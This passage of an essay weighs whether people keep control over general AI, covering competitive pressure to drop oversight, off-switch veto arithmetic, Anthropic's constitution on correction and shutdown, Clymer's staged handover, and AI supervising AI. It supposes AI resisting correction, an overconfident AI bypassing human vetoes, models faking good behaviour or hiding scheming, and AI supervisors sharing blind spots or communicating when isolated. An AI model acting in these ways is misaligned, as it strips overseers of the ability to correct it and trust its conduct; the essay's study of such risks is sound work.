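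Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to companies that don't. They could lose before it becomes clear whether the oversight was needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human review adds 5 percent to a company's costs, and that a company without it has a ruinous failure once in fifty years on average. A company that drops review has about an 82 percent chance of avoiding such a failure for ten years, and during that time it can charge less than companies that keep review. If ten companies drop review and their failures are independent, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one has a ruinous failure in those ten years, but the companies that kept review may have gone out of business by then.

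This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong it is. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments treat them well, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count partly because governments depend on citizens' cooperation, but it is hard to say how much of a vote's power comes from that dependence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still needed for important work, they would keep some of their bargaining power.

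### The case for lasting human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting organizations to adopt them all take time. Electricity brought little measurable productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers to benefit. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

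Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, but they don't expect people to approve its every action. If a company required that, they argue, either the person would approve actions without really checking them or the company would lose to a less safe competitor. They recommend audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, and circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset limit. People would leave many lower-level roles but keep the higher-level ones.

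Narayanan and Kapoor propose regulation to counter the danger of competition. Companies in mining, meatpacking and early aviation raced to cut safety costs until regulators made them bear the cost of the harm they caused. They also note that the more careful developers of self-driving cars have done better in business, though four companies are too few to prove this. California's recent ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows that a regulator can still restrain the market leader.

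They give social media as a counterexample, because harm was hard to trace to a particular product and regulators acted slowly. Much of general AI's work may be more like social media than driving, since a bad legal memo or business plan doesn't cause a crash that investigators can examine.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis and concede that very fast adoption could happen before regulators can respond. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes their forecast of slow adoption and argues that outside controls aren't enough if the AI's own aims are wrong. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

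According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan would change this assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The evidence since then is mixed. The best models can complete some software tasks that take a person more than a day, but they fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

The strongest evidence for slow adoption comes from hospitals, courts and roads, where mistakes hurt outsiders and regulators pay attention. But many of the senior positions overseeing AI are inside the companies that develop it. These companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, so adoption could be fastest in the positions where human control matters most.

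The table applies the last three of the eight conditions to general AI. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Condition | People leave some posts | People leave every post |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Residual duties covered | Partly. The people who remain can take on some of them. | Doubtful. AI would have to refuse improper orders, and institutions would have less reason to serve people. |
| 7. Capable people elsewhere | Yes, if they keep the higher posts. | No. AI would hold those posts. |
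| 8. Savings and acceptance | Probably, though some workers and users will object. | Unclear. Savings could be large, but people with little influence might object without effect. |

### What is a veto worth?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to help show when a person's power to stop an AI is useful. The AI's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, propose the act and wait for approval, or switch itself off. A person who always judges correctly will approve the good acts and stop the bad ones, so waiting never lowers the expected result.

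Suppose an act gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1, while stopping it gives 0.

- If the AI acts at once, the expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.
- If a perfect judge can veto the act, it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The veto is worth 5. If the probability of the loss falls to 0.001, the expected result is 9.94 without the veto and 9.99 with it, so the veto is worth only 0.05. An instrumental reason for human control can therefore shrink almost to nothing as the AI improves. But if the rare loss is 5,000 instead of 50, the veto is worth 5 again.

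Real people also make mistakes, so a person with a veto might stop only a share *r* of the bad acts, and also a share *s* of the good ones. When the chance of losing 50 is 0.1, the veto is worth 5*r* − 9*s*, and someone who stops 80 percent of the bad acts and 10 percent of the good ones adds 3.1. When the chance is 0.001, the veto is worth 0.05*r* − 9.99*s*, and the same person lowers the result by almost 1. At that lower chance, even someone who stopped every bad act would do more harm than good if they also stopped more than about one good act in 200.

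A person who can't judge an act at all can't improve the expected result. Approving everything leaves it at 4, and stopping half of all acts at random cuts it to 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. That assumption may be too optimistic for general AI, because the AI's most important acts could be the hardest for its supervisors to understand. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error.

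The AI in this model decides whether to wait based on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates a 0.001 chance of losing 50 when the true chance is 0.1. Suppose also that the person stops every bad act and 1 percent of the good ones. By the AI's estimate, the veto does slightly more harm than good, so it should act without waiting. At the true risk, the veto is worth 4.91. An overconfident AI would therefore bypass people when they could help most. This is a reason not to let the AI decide when human control has become unnecessary.

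### Handing over in stages

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it, retrain it or shut it down "during the current period of AI development". Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent, but it may not lie, sabotage or escape to prevent a correction. Not undermining these efforts generally takes priority over Claude's other ethical values. The company's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that this is because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, not because safety is ultimately more important than ethics.

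Anthropic supports this with four cases:

| | The AI has good values | The AI has bad values |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts correction | People lose a little value by overruling it. | People can avert disasters. |
| It resists correction | Things may go well, but partly by luck. | The result could be catastrophic. |

An AI that accepts correction loses little if it is good and prevents a great deal of harm if it is bad. The argument depends on that loss staying small, and the off-switch calculation shows how it could grow if people often stopped a very reliable AI by mistake.

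Anthropic says it will give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. In its view, that trust should depend on how well people understand an AI's intentions and abilities, through direct checks, a track record or both, and on the situation and level of risk. Its constitution for Claude sets no measurable threshold for trust and says that people and AI still need to develop the tools for judging it. A track record alone could mislead if the model can tell when someone is testing it.

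Anthropic supports human oversight as a means to an end, but it also wants Claude to value oversight for its own sake. Otherwise, Claude could wrongly judge itself trustworthy and conclude that the reason for oversight no longer applied. Anthropic admits that it may restrict a trustworthy AI in ways the company would regret.

Another objection is that Anthropic's official processes have the final say. The company sells Claude, and the constitution acknowledges that a wiser civilization would develop AI with less commercial pressure. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to promise at least to consult the constitution's lead author and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the constitution, and to disclose when it overrides either. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* worries that if developers give an AI complicated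 values, its refusal to cooperate is no longer a clear sign that something has gone wrong.

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, explains in more detail when developers could hand over their own work. Clymer considers the work handed over once AI does most of the research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. This could happen without anyone deciding it. If AI agents completed 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, it would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts to review each task for ten minutes.

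Clymer would hand over to AI agents once they are both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. To test the agents' ability, developers could use them for several months, try hard to make them fail, and remove recent safety research from their training data to see whether they can rediscover it. Trust is harder to establish, because developers need evidence that the agents aren't faking good behavior and will stay safe throughout the task. The standard is relative because human researchers also make mistakes and leak secrets.

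In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. Clymer's answer is to train AI agents to improve their views over time as careful people do, then have each generation check and train a slightly more capable one. If each handover to the next generation had a 99 percent chance of preserving safety, the chance of preserving it through fifty handovers would be about 60 percent. Fifty handovers would take about ten years at one every two and a half months. Clymer thinks the errors need not build up, because each generation could find and repair faults before passing the work on.

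That answer depends on detecting deception. Another commenter argued that training an AI not to show signs of scheming may only teach it to hide them. Clymer suggested using one detection tool to check whether training against another had worked. The commenter replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the scheming or only its signs. Clymer agreed that this requires great care, and regards avoiding such deception as the main problem for human researchers to solve. Until they solve it, the proposal doesn't give developers a way to show what it requires.

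### Could AI supervise AI?

AI supervisors could read far more than people can. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simple, reliable systems to watch more capable ones. Clymer describes arrangements where several AI agents test one another, so that all of them would have to misbehave at about the same time to escape notice.

As with redundant software, the supervisors need to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three supervisors misses 10 percent of dangerous acts. All three would miss about one act in 20 if half of each supervisor's misses came from a shared blind spot, compared with one in 1,000 if their misses were independent. Supervisors might also influence one another, as suggested by the OpenAI agents that communicated when they should have been isolated.

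People's blind spots probably differ from an AI's, so a person who catches few errors may still catch some that every AI supervisor misses. Clymer accepts that a harmful idea that a human overseer would notice could still spread through a population of identical agents, so he wants the agents to be as different from one another as people are from them.

AI supervisors also need someone to choose their goals and decide when to replace them. If another AI does that, someone has to do the same for that AI. In its research, Forethought defends an eventual handover anyway, arguing that on several plausible views, good decisions matter more than whether people help make them. Even on those views, someone has to establish before the handover that the AI's decisions will be good.

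### Could people come back?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible". Skills may begin to disappear before AI takes over the work, because a student who expects AI to do an auditor's job in ten years has little reason to train as one. Suppose a profession has 10,000 members, evenly spread over forty-year careers. If nobody joins, 250 leave each year, and after twenty years half the members remain, all in the second half of their careers. AT&T lost its ability to connect calls by hand in much the same way.

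But people wouldn't have to do all of the AI's work themselves to regain control. AT&T recovered from its 1990 collapse by returning to an earlier version of its software, and an AI developer could return to an earlier model. Anthropic has promised to keep, for as long as the company exists, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of nearly every model it has released. It made the promise partly out of concern for the models' welfare, but the stored weights would also let it restore an older model. Restoring one helps only if the older model lacks the fault, and if someone notices the problem and has the authority to order the change.

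Dependence on AI can make stopping it too harmful even when the off switch still works. In the off-switch example with a 10 percent risk, stopping the AI caused no loss. If hospitals and power grids relied on the AI and stopping it caused a loss of 40, the expected result would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 with a perfect veto and 4 without one. The veto would then improve the expected result by 1 instead of 5. If stopping the AI caused a loss of more than 50, a sensible person would never use the veto.

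Institutions may be harder to restore than skills. The Yokohama railway brought its drivers back quickly partly because it wanted to. If AI ran much of the economy, the companies and governments that profited from it might oppose bringing people back, and people who had lost their economic power would have little to bargain with.

Some preparation could make withdrawal easier to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing AI systems so that people can reverse what the systems do. Bainbridge advised letting plant operators run the process by hand for part of each shift. Similarly, an organization could regularly spend a day working without its AI, or with an older model, to see which essential services it could keep going. Such rehearsals cost money, and a company that skipped them could undercut its rivals, so regulators would probably have to require them.
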